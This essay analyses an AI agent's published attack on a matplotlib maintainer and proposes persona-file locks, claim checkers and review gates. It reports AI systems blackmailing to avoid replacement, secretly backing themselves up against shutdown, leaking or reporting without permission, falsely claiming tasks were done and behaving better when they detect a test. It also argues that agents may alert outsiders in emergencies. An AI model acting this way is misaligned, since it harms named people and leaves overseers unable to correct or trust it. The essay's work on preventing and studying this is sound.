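Reading an agent's posts and answering complaints can limit the damage from a false accusation, but how to prevent one depends on its cause. If language models tend to attack people who obstruct them, their developers have to correct that in training. If the hostility comes from the persona file, operators and the makers of the agent software can do more to prevent it. If an operator orders the attack, the operator is using the agent for ordinary harassment, which the model may refuse to carry out.

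Public evidence shows fairly clearly that a language model wrote the post attacking Scott Shambaugh. The evidence about what led the model to write it is much weaker.

### Timing and writing style

The account was regularly active for 59 hours, which one person could hardly have kept up by hand. Shambaugh, writing on The Shamblog, called the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. But he acknowledged that someone might have instructed the agent at the start of the session to hit back at anyone who tried to stop it. The operator could also have sent a message at any point in the eight hours before the attack.

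The agent's posts were about a thousand words each and followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. They had many habits of AI prose, such as frequent dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and the same intensity throughout. The operator's later statement wandered and contained spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also noticed that the statement had curly apostrophes and the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that someone typed the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

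All this makes it unlikely that a person wrote the attack. But a model's prose looks much the same whether it is following a schedule or has just received an order, so the style is weak evidence about the operator's role.

### The persona file

The operator published what they said was the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which The Shamblog reproduces. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and lists "core truths" that include "Have strong opinions", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech". Under "Don't stand down", it includes the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." A model playing this role could easily treat a rejection as bullying and a public attack as standing its ground.

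The full file is milder than those headings suggest. "Call things out" is mostly about warning someone who is about to do something stupid, and it includes the advice "Charm over cruelty". The only rule described as a real one is, in coarser words, not to be obnoxious or leak private information. The attack broke at least the first part of that rule. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Another writer he quotes called it "a very tame configuration". If they are right, a ban on openly malicious persona files would not have prevented the attack.

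It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines. The operator may have written the file much as it stands, since "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes. But the agent could also edit the file, and many other lines read like AI text. The line about strong opinions may come from the prompt that OpenClaw publishes for giving agents more personality. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, and that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had absorbed material there. However, the free-speech line contains the misspelling "ammendment", which makes it less likely that the agent wrote it.

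The right safeguard depends on whether the operator or the agent made the persona combative. Operators can be warned against writing such a persona, but stopping an agent from gradually making itself more combative requires software that locks the persona file or asks the operator to approve each change. The file in this case only told the agent to inform the user of changes.

The file may not be genuine, either. A post on the agent's blog contains the same text without the last few lines, but the operator could upload to that blog, so the match is only weak evidence that the file is genuine.

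### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh put the probability that the agent acted without direction at 75%, an estimate that covers both possible histories of the persona file. He noted that nobody had much reason to expect the post to attract attention, and that someone trolling him would probably not have made the agent apologise and then leave other people alone. The first post also stayed online after the apology, which suggested that nobody was supervising the agent.

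Shambaugh put the probability that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, partly because the operator stayed anonymous, was silent for six days and gave a half-hearted apology. Enthusiasm for OpenClaw also gave the operator a reason to exaggerate the agent's independence. The operator may have had a financial motive too, because someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading online, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists with no connection to the operator.

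The remaining 5% went to the possibility that a person was pretending to be an agent. No agent was known to have done anything like this before, and a Tsinghua University study had estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots.

These are one careful person's estimates. The 59-hour record and the speed of the writing are strong evidence against a person posing as an agent. They are much weaker evidence of whether an agent acted alone or followed an order, so the split between 75% and 20% rests largely on the operator's word and on guesses about motive.

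The word "autonomous" also needs some care here, because the operator wanted the blog to cover the agent's dealings with people on GitHub and sometimes told it to "respond how you want". A post about the rejected code was therefore close to what the operator had asked for, though the operator had not asked for hostility.

### Reasons for doubt

Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* points to a page titled "Today's Topic" that appeared on the agent's blog before the attack. The page was a template with blanks for a subject, a key insight and how it had changed the agent's thinking. Gizmodo concludes that somebody probably directed the agent to produce exaggerated posts, in which case a careless person was responsible. The template suggests that the dramatic first-person style came from the set-up, but it does not show that anyone chose Shambaugh as a target,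 because it is a form for describing lessons learned and has no blank for an opponent.

A reader of The Shamblog thought the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts, and from its persona file, for the agent to have written it alone, and suspected that the operator was playing a character through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. This is possible, but a model's tone can also change sharply when its input changes from a coding task to a rejection. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) argued that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

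Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, are more confident that the agent acted on its own. They searched posts on X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want, or behaving in related ways, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to score each report out of nine. The matplotlib attack received an eight, the highest score among 698 incidents. They attribute the attack to "strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting", largely because the persona file was not designed to cause an attack. They got that file from the operator, so the high score should not count as separate evidence that the operator told the truth.

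### The missing records

The most useful record would be any messages the operator sent in the half hour between when Shambaugh closed the code request and the attack. If the operator ordered an attack on him specifically, the order would probably be in those messages, because neither the operator nor the agent had a known reason to single him out earlier. A general order to retaliate could be in an older message or in the agent's memory files.

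Shambaugh asked for the edit history of SOUL.md, which could date the combative lines. The session transcripts could show whether the agent or the operator added them. The exact text the model received before it wrote the post would also show what it had read elsewhere, including on Moltbook. The operator has deleted the agent's machine, but the company that supplied the model may have kept some of these records.

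With that text and the name of the model, researchers could run the same input hundreds of times on that model and others. If nearly every model produced an attack, the instructions and context would be the main cause. If only one did, its developer would bear more responsibility. Researchers could also remove "Don't stand down" and see whether attacks became less common.

### *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues published the Discord conversations of the agents in their two-week laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos*, so readers can see who asked for what. Four of the six agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

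The agents rarely pursued goals unprompted, and faulty scheduling does not fully explain why. The researchers installed a corrected version of OpenClaw on 10 February, the day before the attack on Shambaugh, and still did not see the agents organise long-running work without explicit instructions.

This makes it less likely that an agent would begin a campaign against someone unprompted. It is weaker evidence about the matplotlib agent, whose operator had told it to set reminders for almost everything and manage them itself. That agent was also reacting to a rejection, which takes less initiative than finding a target.

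The study's most relevant case happened after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as the owner of Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, told it about a made-up emergency in which a man was planning violence. The man's name was a version of "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. The researcher told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and other people. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, which failed only because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, participants were asking about the message.

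Ash was following an order, so the case is not evidence that models attack people spontaneously. It shows that an agent may not check a serious accusation when the person making it appears to be its owner. In another case, an agent refused to post a fake system announcement designed to spread false information to other agents. The outcome may have depended on who seemed to be asking, but the researchers did not repeat the cases often enough to establish that.

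In another episode, it is less clear whether anyone directed the attack. After a researcher persuaded Ash to disable its own email program to protect a secret, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash posted a long defence of its conduct to Moltbook. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a public "arrests" list for credential theft, although the researcher had given Ash the supposed password voluntarily. That agent's instructions are unknown. Its target was software, but it would need no extra ability to make a similar accusation about a person.

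### Agents asked to harm someone

*AgentHarm* (2024) was an early test of whether agents would use simulated tools to carry out harmful requests. It drew on companies' usage policies to decide what counts as malicious, including Anthropic's ban on coordinating the harassment of an individual. The paper also warned that agents might resist misuse less well than chatbots. Because the user asks for the harm, a high score shows that a model complies with harmful requests, not that it would attack someone without being asked.

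*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a collection of simulated tests published by Anthropic, includes a newer example. In one test, a fictional company director asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about another board member whose vote she wanted. The model found a restricted personnel note about an undisclosed relationship and drafted a veiled threat for her to send, which it described as "entirely deniable". This was blackmail at a user's request, and the collection does not report how often the model did this.

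Rates are available for a related scenario in which a founder asks an agent to help conceal a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. So a dishonest operator's choice of model can greatly affect whether the agent complies, though a model that refuses to falsify records might still write a smear.

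### Threats to expose someone

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* recounts Anthropic's best-known test of 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Nobody asked the model for blackmail, but it often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic later tested 16 models from several companies.

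The scenario pressured the model by combining a threat to its continued operation with a secret it could exploit. Even so, the blackmail threat came from the model, and changes to training greatly reduced the behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

Anthropic now thinks most of the problem came from a model's initial training on text, and that later safety training failed to correct it. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. Showing a model examples of good conduct in similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the examples also explained the values behind that conduct. Developers therefore have real influence over whether an agent threatens people.

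A model that passes a well-known test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in this scenario but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar ones. Lynch and colleagues note that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

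### Accusations nobody asked for

SnitchBench, a 2025 test by the software developer Theo Browne, measures how often models report apparent corporate wrongdoing to outsiders. Willison reports that when the models were told to act boldly and could send email, they contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80%, while OpenAI's o4-mini contacted the government in just over a quarter.

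No one told these models to accuse anybody, but they were told to be bold. That makes the test closer to the matplotlib case than to one in which a model has no encouragement. The instruction in the matplotlib case, "Don't stand down", also concerned temperament and named no target.

Newer models did this less often in a scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested. An agent at a fictional AI company discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and managers told the agent to drop the matter. The agent had instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", but the testers avoided suggesting that it contact outsiders. Across 13 models, the agent sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for three of those runs, six other models for one each, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for none. The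 scenario differs too much from SnitchBench for a comparison of the rates to show how much models have improved.

In the scenario about the founder's suspicious payment, several models acted against him. In one run, GPT-5.5 passed information from his laptop to a lawyer and later warned investors by name not to rely on his figures, although he had told it to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also contacted the victims in some runs. The founder was hiding something, so these warnings were accurate, unlike the claims about Shambaugh's motives. But a model can misread the evidence, and an agent that misunderstood a county record about Nora Falk might email her clients just as readily.

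Lynch and colleagues also built a scenario based on MJ Rathbun, but used it to test how the agent responds when its operator shuts it down. Gemini copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the public copy, it made a secret backup. Gemini was disobedient and deceptive, but the published account describes no attack on a person, so the test does not reproduce what happened to Shambaugh.

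Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which reports tests of a new model, rates Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour. The two models could still differ greatly in one rare behaviour, such as publishing an attack after a rejection.

### Changing the model or the instructions

The clearest attempt to separate the two causes used a different task, in which Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused for ethical reasons in every example, so the right answer was always no. When told that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered yes 74.4% of the time. When told instead that answering yes would discourage refusals, it answered yes 3.3% of the time.

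The model and the examples were the same, so the change in wording caused the difference. But GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer only 11.1% of the time with the same warning, so the model mattered too. The comparison between companies is less reliable because the testers chose examples involving values that Claude models tend to defend.

If attacks on people work similarly, they have no single source. A combative persona file may be harmless with one model and dangerous with another, and an operator who switches between models, as Rathbun's did, may not know which combination is running. Developers should therefore test their models with the kinds of persona files people use. Operators shouldn't assume that a model that behaves well with a neutral prompt will also behave well with instructions never to back down. Whatever causes a model to write an attack, a review gate can stop it from being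 posted unread.

### Rates in ordinary use

None of these tests can show how often agents attack people in everyday use. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to estimate failure rates. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, then adjusted them by testing them on particular models. A model may score well because the testers never found the version that would have made it misbehave. Lynch and colleagues' samples were also small, so a model that does nothing wrong in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 16%, the upper end of their 95% confidence interval.

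Reports from real users avoid the artificial settings but have other problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last. That is growth by a factor of 4.9, while posts that might describe such incidents grew by a factor of 1.7. Agents may have misbehaved more often, or more people may have used them and posted good evidence. The count also covers only what people chose to share on X, and screenshots can be faked.

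The most important missing number is how often a named person refuses a request from an agent that can publish. Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, but nobody knows how many were real, active or able to post elsewhere. If one refusal in a thousand led to an attack, testers would need about 3,000 realistic runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At that rate, a million refusals would produce about a thousand attacks.

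## Rules for a model that writes about real people without review

Developers and operators can decide in advance what an agent may post about a named person, even though nobody knows how often an agent will attack someone who turns it down. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish relevant rules. Anthropic's usage rules apply to the people who use its models, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists mostly of instructions to the models.

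### Anthropic's rules for operators

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It forbids using Claude to shame, humiliate, bully or harass individuals, or to spread misleading information about them. It also forbids compiling a dossier on someone or unmasking an anonymous account in order to harass or harm the person. Journalism is exempt from this last rule unless its purpose is to harass or harm.

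No rule in the policy mentions defamation, but a false accusation against Nora Falk, the engineer in the footbridge example, would still fall under the ban on misleading information and probably under the general ban on breaking the law. The agent's operator could not use the excuse that it had acted alone, because the policy makes users responsible for what their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Anthropic monitors use of its models and can suspend an account. Suspension is a weaker threat against someone like the operator in the matplotlib case, who switched between companies so that none saw everything the agent did.

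The policy requires human review in some areas, but not for posts about people. If a construction firm used Claude to screen engineers, it would have to tell Falk that it had used AI, and a qualified person would have to review any recommendation to reject her before the firm acted on it. Nobody has to review a blog post accusing her of forgery, although the post could keep her from getting the same job. The screening rule would give Scott Shambaugh some protection from the hiring software he worried about, but a reviewer who saw only a summary might not realise that the accusation came from an agent whose code Shambaugh had rejected.

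Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of prohibited agent use, most of which involve large-scale abuse or deception. They include harassment campaigns across several platforms, impersonation, and profiles of people's sensitive characteristics. None describes a single agent publishing a single post about one person. But Anthropic presents the list as incomplete, and the general ban on shaming people still applies.

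Agents that communicate directly with outside users must also disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. It is unclear whether someone who finds a blog post through a search engine counts as such a user.

### OpenAI's rules for models

OpenAI (2025) came closer to addressing the problem in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. It listed sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media might amplify as a mistake a model might make while trying to do its job. The recommended precautions included avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects. OpenAI also instructed models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. A public post is also hard to reverse, because people and search engines can copy it before anyone takes it down.

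OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes attention to the people affected and to professional norms. Both values should protect someone who never used the model.

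*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the new examples. A user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model is supposed to leave out the pregnancy. This protects the user, but the same reasoning applies to a stranger whose medical history an agent finds while researching a post.

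A change to OpenAI's Model Spec may weaken the protection of third parties. The spec ranks its rules by authority, so that a user can explicitly override a user-level rule but nobody can override a root-level one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the rule on controlling and communicating side effects has moved from root to user level. An operator who tells his agent to post whatever it likes without asking might therefore be overriding that rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

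Root-level rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. That should help a target whose home address an agent has found. It would help someone in Shambaugh's position less, because a cruel guess about a person's motives often breaks no law.

Mowshowitz also describes two additions that matter for agents. A model should not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not post an accusation should not ask another agent to post it. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. Without that rule, a model that mistook Falk for a character in a test might publish something about her that it would have withheld had it known she was real.

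OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules are easier to test, since an operator can see whether an agent opened a source before it posted, but character might help more in situations the rules don't cover. In Anthropic's own experiments, models misbehaved less after seeing the reasons for good conduct as well as examples of it, which gives some support to the emphasis on character.

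### Persona files and default instructions

OpenClaw's default instructions to ask before posting are more specific than anything in Anthropic's policy, but the operator or the agent itself can rewrite them.

The persona file published by MJ Rathbun's operator and reproduced on The Shamblog conflicted with several precautions OpenAI recommends. The agent was instructed to stop hedging and "Commit to a take", whereas OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty. It was also instructed to work things out for itself and ask only when stuck. The line "Everything else is fair game" followed a ban on obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information. The file contained no instruction to be accurate about other people.

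### A decision procedure

Before an agent publicly names a real person in text that nobody has reviewed, it could answer seven questions. Some follow from published rules or court decisions, and the rest are inferences from the cases.

| Question | If the answer is no | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers need the name, and each personal detail, to follow the point? | Leave it out | Inferred, by extension from OpenAI's concern for privacy |
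| Has the agent opened a source that supports each factual claim? | Cut the claim | Partly sourced: OpenAI asks models to avoid factual errors, and a Munich court expected Google to compare its summaries with the pages they cited |
| Is the text free of guesses about motive or character? | Cut them | Inferred, and stricter than US law |
| Are the agent and its operator outside the dispute? | Give the draft to a person | Inferred from the matplotlib case |
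| Has the person had a chance to answer any serious criticism? | Ask once and wait | Inferred from journalistic practice |
| Would holding the text as a draft cause real harm? | Hold it | Partly sourced: OpenAI on actions that are hard to reverse, and Yao on approval before high-risk ones |
| Does the post disclose that an AI agent wrote it and give a contact that a person reads? | Add whatever is missing | Disclosure extends Anthropic's rule for agents that talk to outsiders; the contact is inferred |

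A human should read any accusation of crime, dishonesty or professional misconduct before the agent publishes it, even if all seven answers are yes, unless the agent is only reporting an official finding such as a conviction. Such accusations do the most harm if they are false.

The agent must have opened the source, because models can attribute claims to pages that do not contain them, as Google's summaries did in the Munich case. A search preview is not enough, and neither is the agent's own memory file, which may contain only what the agent wrote earlier. The agent should also confirm that the source is about the right person by matching at least one detail besides the name, such as an employer or a town. This check might have prevented Google's AI Mode from confusing the German doctor with a convicted man.

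If a post must mention a false allegation, it should repeat only as much as readers need and state in the same sentence that it is false. If the person is anonymous, the agent should not try to find out who they are.

The rule against guessing at people's motives makes sense for an unattended agent because its guesses may express nobody's opinion. The rule would be too strict for a human columnist, who believes the guess and can defend it later, and US courts would protect many of the guesses it excludes. The agent can still quote a reason the person gave, or describe what the person did and let readers judge it.

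A message asking someone to respond to an unflattering post that will appear tomorrow may sound like a threat, especially if the agent wants something from them. An agent that is in a dispute with that person should therefore not send one. Any other agent should send a single message that identifies the agent as an AI, sets out the factual claims and gives a reasonable deadline. It should not treat silence as an admission, since many people ignore messages from bots.

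Disclosure saves readers from guessing who wrote something. Readers of Shambaugh's last post on The Shamblog decided that a commenter promoting agent software was an AI. Someone replied that they had no proof and were defaming the commenter.

### The matplotlib post

The agent put Shambaugh's full name in the title of its blog post, but readers did not need his name. The operator wanted a blog about the agent's work, and "a maintainer closed my request" would have been enough for that.

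Some of the factual claims had good sources. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's accepted contributions on GitHub, and it had its own measurements of the speedup. It had no source for the invented details or for the claim that he felt threatened. Shambaugh gave his reason for closing the request in a comment, which the agent had evidently processed, because it quoted the comment in its second post.

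Cutting the guesses about motive would have removed most of the attack, including the accusations of insecurity and prejudice. The agent was also the rejected contributor, so it should have sent its draft to the operator, however accurate the draft was. Shambaugh heard about the post only after it was online. He had already explained the closure, so the agent had little left to ask him.

Waiting would have done no harm, since the code saved about seven microseconds per operation and matplotlib would have worked just as well the next day. The operator had asked for a blog partly to keep up with the agent's work without receiving messages. A private page would have served that purpose, and only the operator would have read the agent's complaint about Shambaugh.

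The agent's website disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent, which helped Shambaugh a good deal. But the site gave him no way to contact the operator, so he had to publicly ask the person to come forward.

These rules would still have allowed a legitimate post. It could have reported that the agent submitted a change, that the change cut running time by 36% in the agent's own tests, and that the project closed the request because it had reserved the task for new human contributors. The agent could then have argued that projects should judge code by its quality, regardless of who wrote it. Many programmers hold that view, and the agent could have defended it without speculating about Shambaugh.

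### Criticism that should be published

Suppose the same footbridge blog covers a fictional county commissioner, Arlo Venn. At a public meeting in March, Venn promised an independent inspection before the footbridge opened. The minutes of a June meeting record that he voted to cancel the inspection and save $40,000. The agent has opened the official minutes of both meetings. In its draft, it reports the promise and the vote, and argues that the county should not open the footbridge without an inspection.

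Venn's name is necessary because voters are entitled to know how an elected official voted. The draft omits his address and family, which are irrelevant. The minutes support both factual claims. The agent cut a sentence saying that he wanted to please the builder because no source supported it. The remaining text may still embarrass Venn, which is probably appropriate because it accurately describes a broken promise.

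The agent has no stake in the decision, but it has to check whether the operator does. He might be a rival candidate or work for a company that lost the contract. If he has a stake, a person should take over the draft, and any post should disclose the connection. In this case, the operator has no stake beyond an interest in bridges.

The agent emails Venn's office on Tuesday and asks for a reply by Thursday evening. The office replies that a state engineer examined the footbridge in May. Before publishing the post, the agent finds the state's report, adds it to the draft and narrows its criticism to the lack of an independent inspection.

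The footbridge opens on Saturday, so a draft that waits until Monday for review would reach readers too late. The post does not accuse Venn of a crime or dishonesty, and official records support its claims. The agent should publish it on Friday with a notice that an AI wrote it and an address that the operator checks. A rule against all unreviewed posts about named people would block it. Such a rule would protect engineers from false accusations, but it would also protect officials from accurate reporting.

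### Training and instructions an operator cannot override

These questions help only if something makes the agent answer them honestly. A model told never to back down might classify its theory about Shambaugh's insecurity as a well-supported fact.

Training has the advantage of applying in whatever software an operator uses. It can also change how models treat people, and Anthropic used it to eliminate blackmail in its own best-known test. But threatening to expose an affair is plainly wrong, while the line between harsh criticism and a smear is often hard to draw. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The colleague's pregnancy seems to be one of the easy examples. A model that has learned only from easy cases might publish the guess about Shambaugh or refuse to criticise Venn.

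A rule that operators cannot override would be useful because it would protect someone other than the operator. An operator can reasonably waive a safeguard that exists for his own benefit, but Falk has not agreed to waive hers. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI limits root-level rules to those it considers necessary for a wide range of developers and users. A root rule against criticising named people would not qualify because it would hinder reporters and biographers. A narrower rule could forbid a model to publish a serious factual accusation that has no source and that no person has reviewed. Where root rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to do nothing, and this usually causes little harm when an agent has a finished draft.

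In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI recognises that agents often have to fill in details missing from their instructions, and asks them to control real-world effects carefully when they do. The matplotlib agent's operator said nearly nothing about how to treat people, so a fixed rule would have supplied much of the missing guidance.

An agent that can edit its own files may also turn its own words into instructions. Under the 2025 Model Spec, web pages, tool results and the model's own earlier messages carry no authority, so an email telling the agent to accuse Falk should count only as information. But OpenClaw inserts the workspace files into the model's context at every turn, according to Shapira and colleagues. If the agent adds a line about fighting back to its persona file, the model may later receive that line as an instruction from the operator, depending on how the software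 labels the file. Locking the persona file so that the agent cannot edit it would prevent this.

Open-weight models limit what any developer can achieve with these safeguards. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and no company can then monitor what it writes or suspend the user's account. Training and fixed rules mainly protect people from careless operators, who use a model without modifying it. People targeted by someone who deliberately builds a harassment tool have to rely on the host and the law.

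### A separate claim checker

A second model, or ordinary software, could check the draft before it goes out. The most reliable check would look for a passage supporting the accusation in the pages the agent had opened, rather than try to decide whether Falk forged a certificate. If it found none, it would hold the post.

The checker should receive the draft and the opened pages, but not the persona file or the writer's notes, which might lead it to the writer's conclusion. It could be required to copy the supporting passage, so that simple software could confirm that those words appear on the page. This would also catch invented quotations like those in the Ars Technica article. The chatbot had apparently failed to open Shambaugh's blog, so there would have been no page to match them against.

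Ordinary software can also check some of the other points without relying on the model's opinion of its own fairness. The interaction log shows which pages the agent opened, and GitHub's records show whether the person the agent names has just rejected its code.

The legal cases offer evidence for and against using a model as the checker. The Aachen court thought Google could have found its error by giving the doctor's objections to its own AI. But when the journalist in *Walters* challenged ChatGPT about the invented lawsuit, it generated a reply vouching for the document. The difference may be that the doctor's objections contained new information, while ChatGPT had only its own earlier answers to work from.

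A checker catches fewer false accusations if it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent writes 1,000 posts about named people and 20 of them contain a false accusation. A checker that catches 80% of these lets 4 through. But if half of the 20 come from a mistake the checker also makes, such as treating two people with the same name as one, it misses all 10 of those. Even if it still catches 8 of the other 10, 12 false accusations go out, three times as many. Using a different company's model as the checker might help, though models trained on much of the same text may make some of the same mistakes.

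The checker will also flag accurate posts. If it is wrong about 5% of the 980 posts without a false accusation, it will flag 49 of them. Even the better checker, which catches 16 false accusations, would be wrong about three quarters of the posts it flags. If the software deletes flagged posts, the public loses 49 accurate ones. If it sends them to the operator, he soon learns that most warnings are mistaken.

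### A review gate on posting

With a review gate, the agent's accusation against Falk stays unpublished if the operator never looks at the draft, whereas without one the same neglect leaves it online. The commenter who was promoting agent software on The Shamblog made this argument, claiming that a system with compulsory approval would have left the attack in a queue as a "pending draft". That is plausible, although the commenter was advertising an early-stage product.

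The software has to enforce the gate, because a prompt asking the model to use its judgement is not enough. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could carry out small tasks such as sending email, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The agents did pass some unusual or suspicious emails to their owners, so an instruction to ask can help, but an agent that detects no problem in its draft has no reason to ask about it.

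People can start approving a model's drafts out of habit. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers, partly because they kept defending the cases after others had questioned whether the cases existed. Yao blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because it looks authoritative. A hobbyist who approves drafts on his phone has less training and less to lose than these lawyers, who had a duty to the court and reputations at stake.

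Some operators would not read what they were asked to approve. The matplotlib operator answered most of the agent's reports of comments by telling it to respond without asking, and would probably have approved everything or switched the approval gate off. The gate would still have changed the evidence. An operator who presses "approve" under an accusation can no longer say that he never saw it, and a court can examine an operator's decision to disable the gate.

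Approval gates work better if they rarely interrupt people. An operator asked to approve every code change and comment would learn to approve without thinking. A gate on posts that name a private person or accuse anyone of serious misconduct would interrupt much less often. It should show the accusation next to the passage that supports it, so that the operator can compare two short texts instead of reading a thousand-word post. Anthropic's policy for high-risk uses sets a useful standard for this review. The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the output, have authority to change it and remain responsible for its accuracy.

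The agent could publish the post about Venn without approval because the post reports an official's public acts from official records. This exception carries some risk, since the agent might misread the minutes. If the agent notified the operator and waited a few hours before publishing, he would have a chance to stop the post, but it would still go out if he forgot about it.

### Corrections

A correction works only if it is made where the false statement appears. MJ Rathbun apologized in a separate post, so someone who found the first post through a search engine might not see the apology. Ars Technica took down the faulty article itself.

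If Falk complains and her records prove accurate, the operator should replace the accusation with a short notice at the same address. The notice could read, "An earlier version of this post falsely accused an engineer of forgery. County records show that the certificate is valid." This tells earlier readers what was wrong without attaching the accusation to her name again. The operator should also make the same correction in the agent's memory file.

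The operator should open the page himself to confirm the change. In several of the cases Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. One reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An agent could similarly tell Falk that it had removed a post that was still online.

Letting the agent handle complaints alone would create another weakness, because the agents in that study sometimes obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some accepted false identities. Someone like Venn could exploit this by sending an official-looking email that demanded the removal of an accurate post. The agent could safely hide a disputed accusation for a day while a person compares the complaint with the sources, but that person should make the final decision.

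### Reporting serious wrongdoing

These rules are all based on the assumption that silence is the safer mistake, which is not always true. Suppose an agent working for the footbridge's builder finds load tests showing the structure will fail under a crowd, along with a message from the director ordering staff to replace the results. If the agent tells only its operator, it may be telling the director himself. People who find such evidence at work sometimes have a duty to report it, and the law often protects them when they do. The agent may also be the only one to have read every file.

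An agent knows less about a company than an employee does. It may have found a discarded draft or a test of an older design, and it cannot ask a colleague in person. It also has no job or reputation to lose if it is wrong, and the same misunderstanding could recur across thousands of companies using the same model. Companies that expect agents to report them may hide files from software that could have found a fault early.

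False evidence is easy to plant. Ash, a laboratory agent, emailed an accusation to its whole mailing list on the word of someone posing as its owner. A rule that encouraged agents to expose wrongdoing would give a malicious person an easy way to make a stranger's agent publish an accusation.

OpenAI's rules favour raising concerns with the people in charge. As Mowshowitz describes them, the model should flag evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and warn users who are making a mistake without substituting its own judgement for theirs. This works well when the user has missed something but is less useful when the user is the wrongdoer, although the model can still refuse to help.

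The better arrangement keeps reports private but lets the agent send them to someone other than the immediate user. A company could name in advance a safety officer or an outside regulator that the agent may contact. That person can examine the load tests, question the director and dismiss a false alarm before it damages anyone's reputation. For a similar reason, the law gives some protection to people who make mistaken reports to the police.

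If nobody has set up such a channel, the agent should stop work on the falsified documents, explain why, and leave the original files as it found them. Imminent danger to life may justify an exception. If the footbridge opens in an hour and nobody at the company responds, a message to the emergency services seems defensible. The agent should describe the load tests, explain where to find them, and send the message only to people who can close the footbridge.
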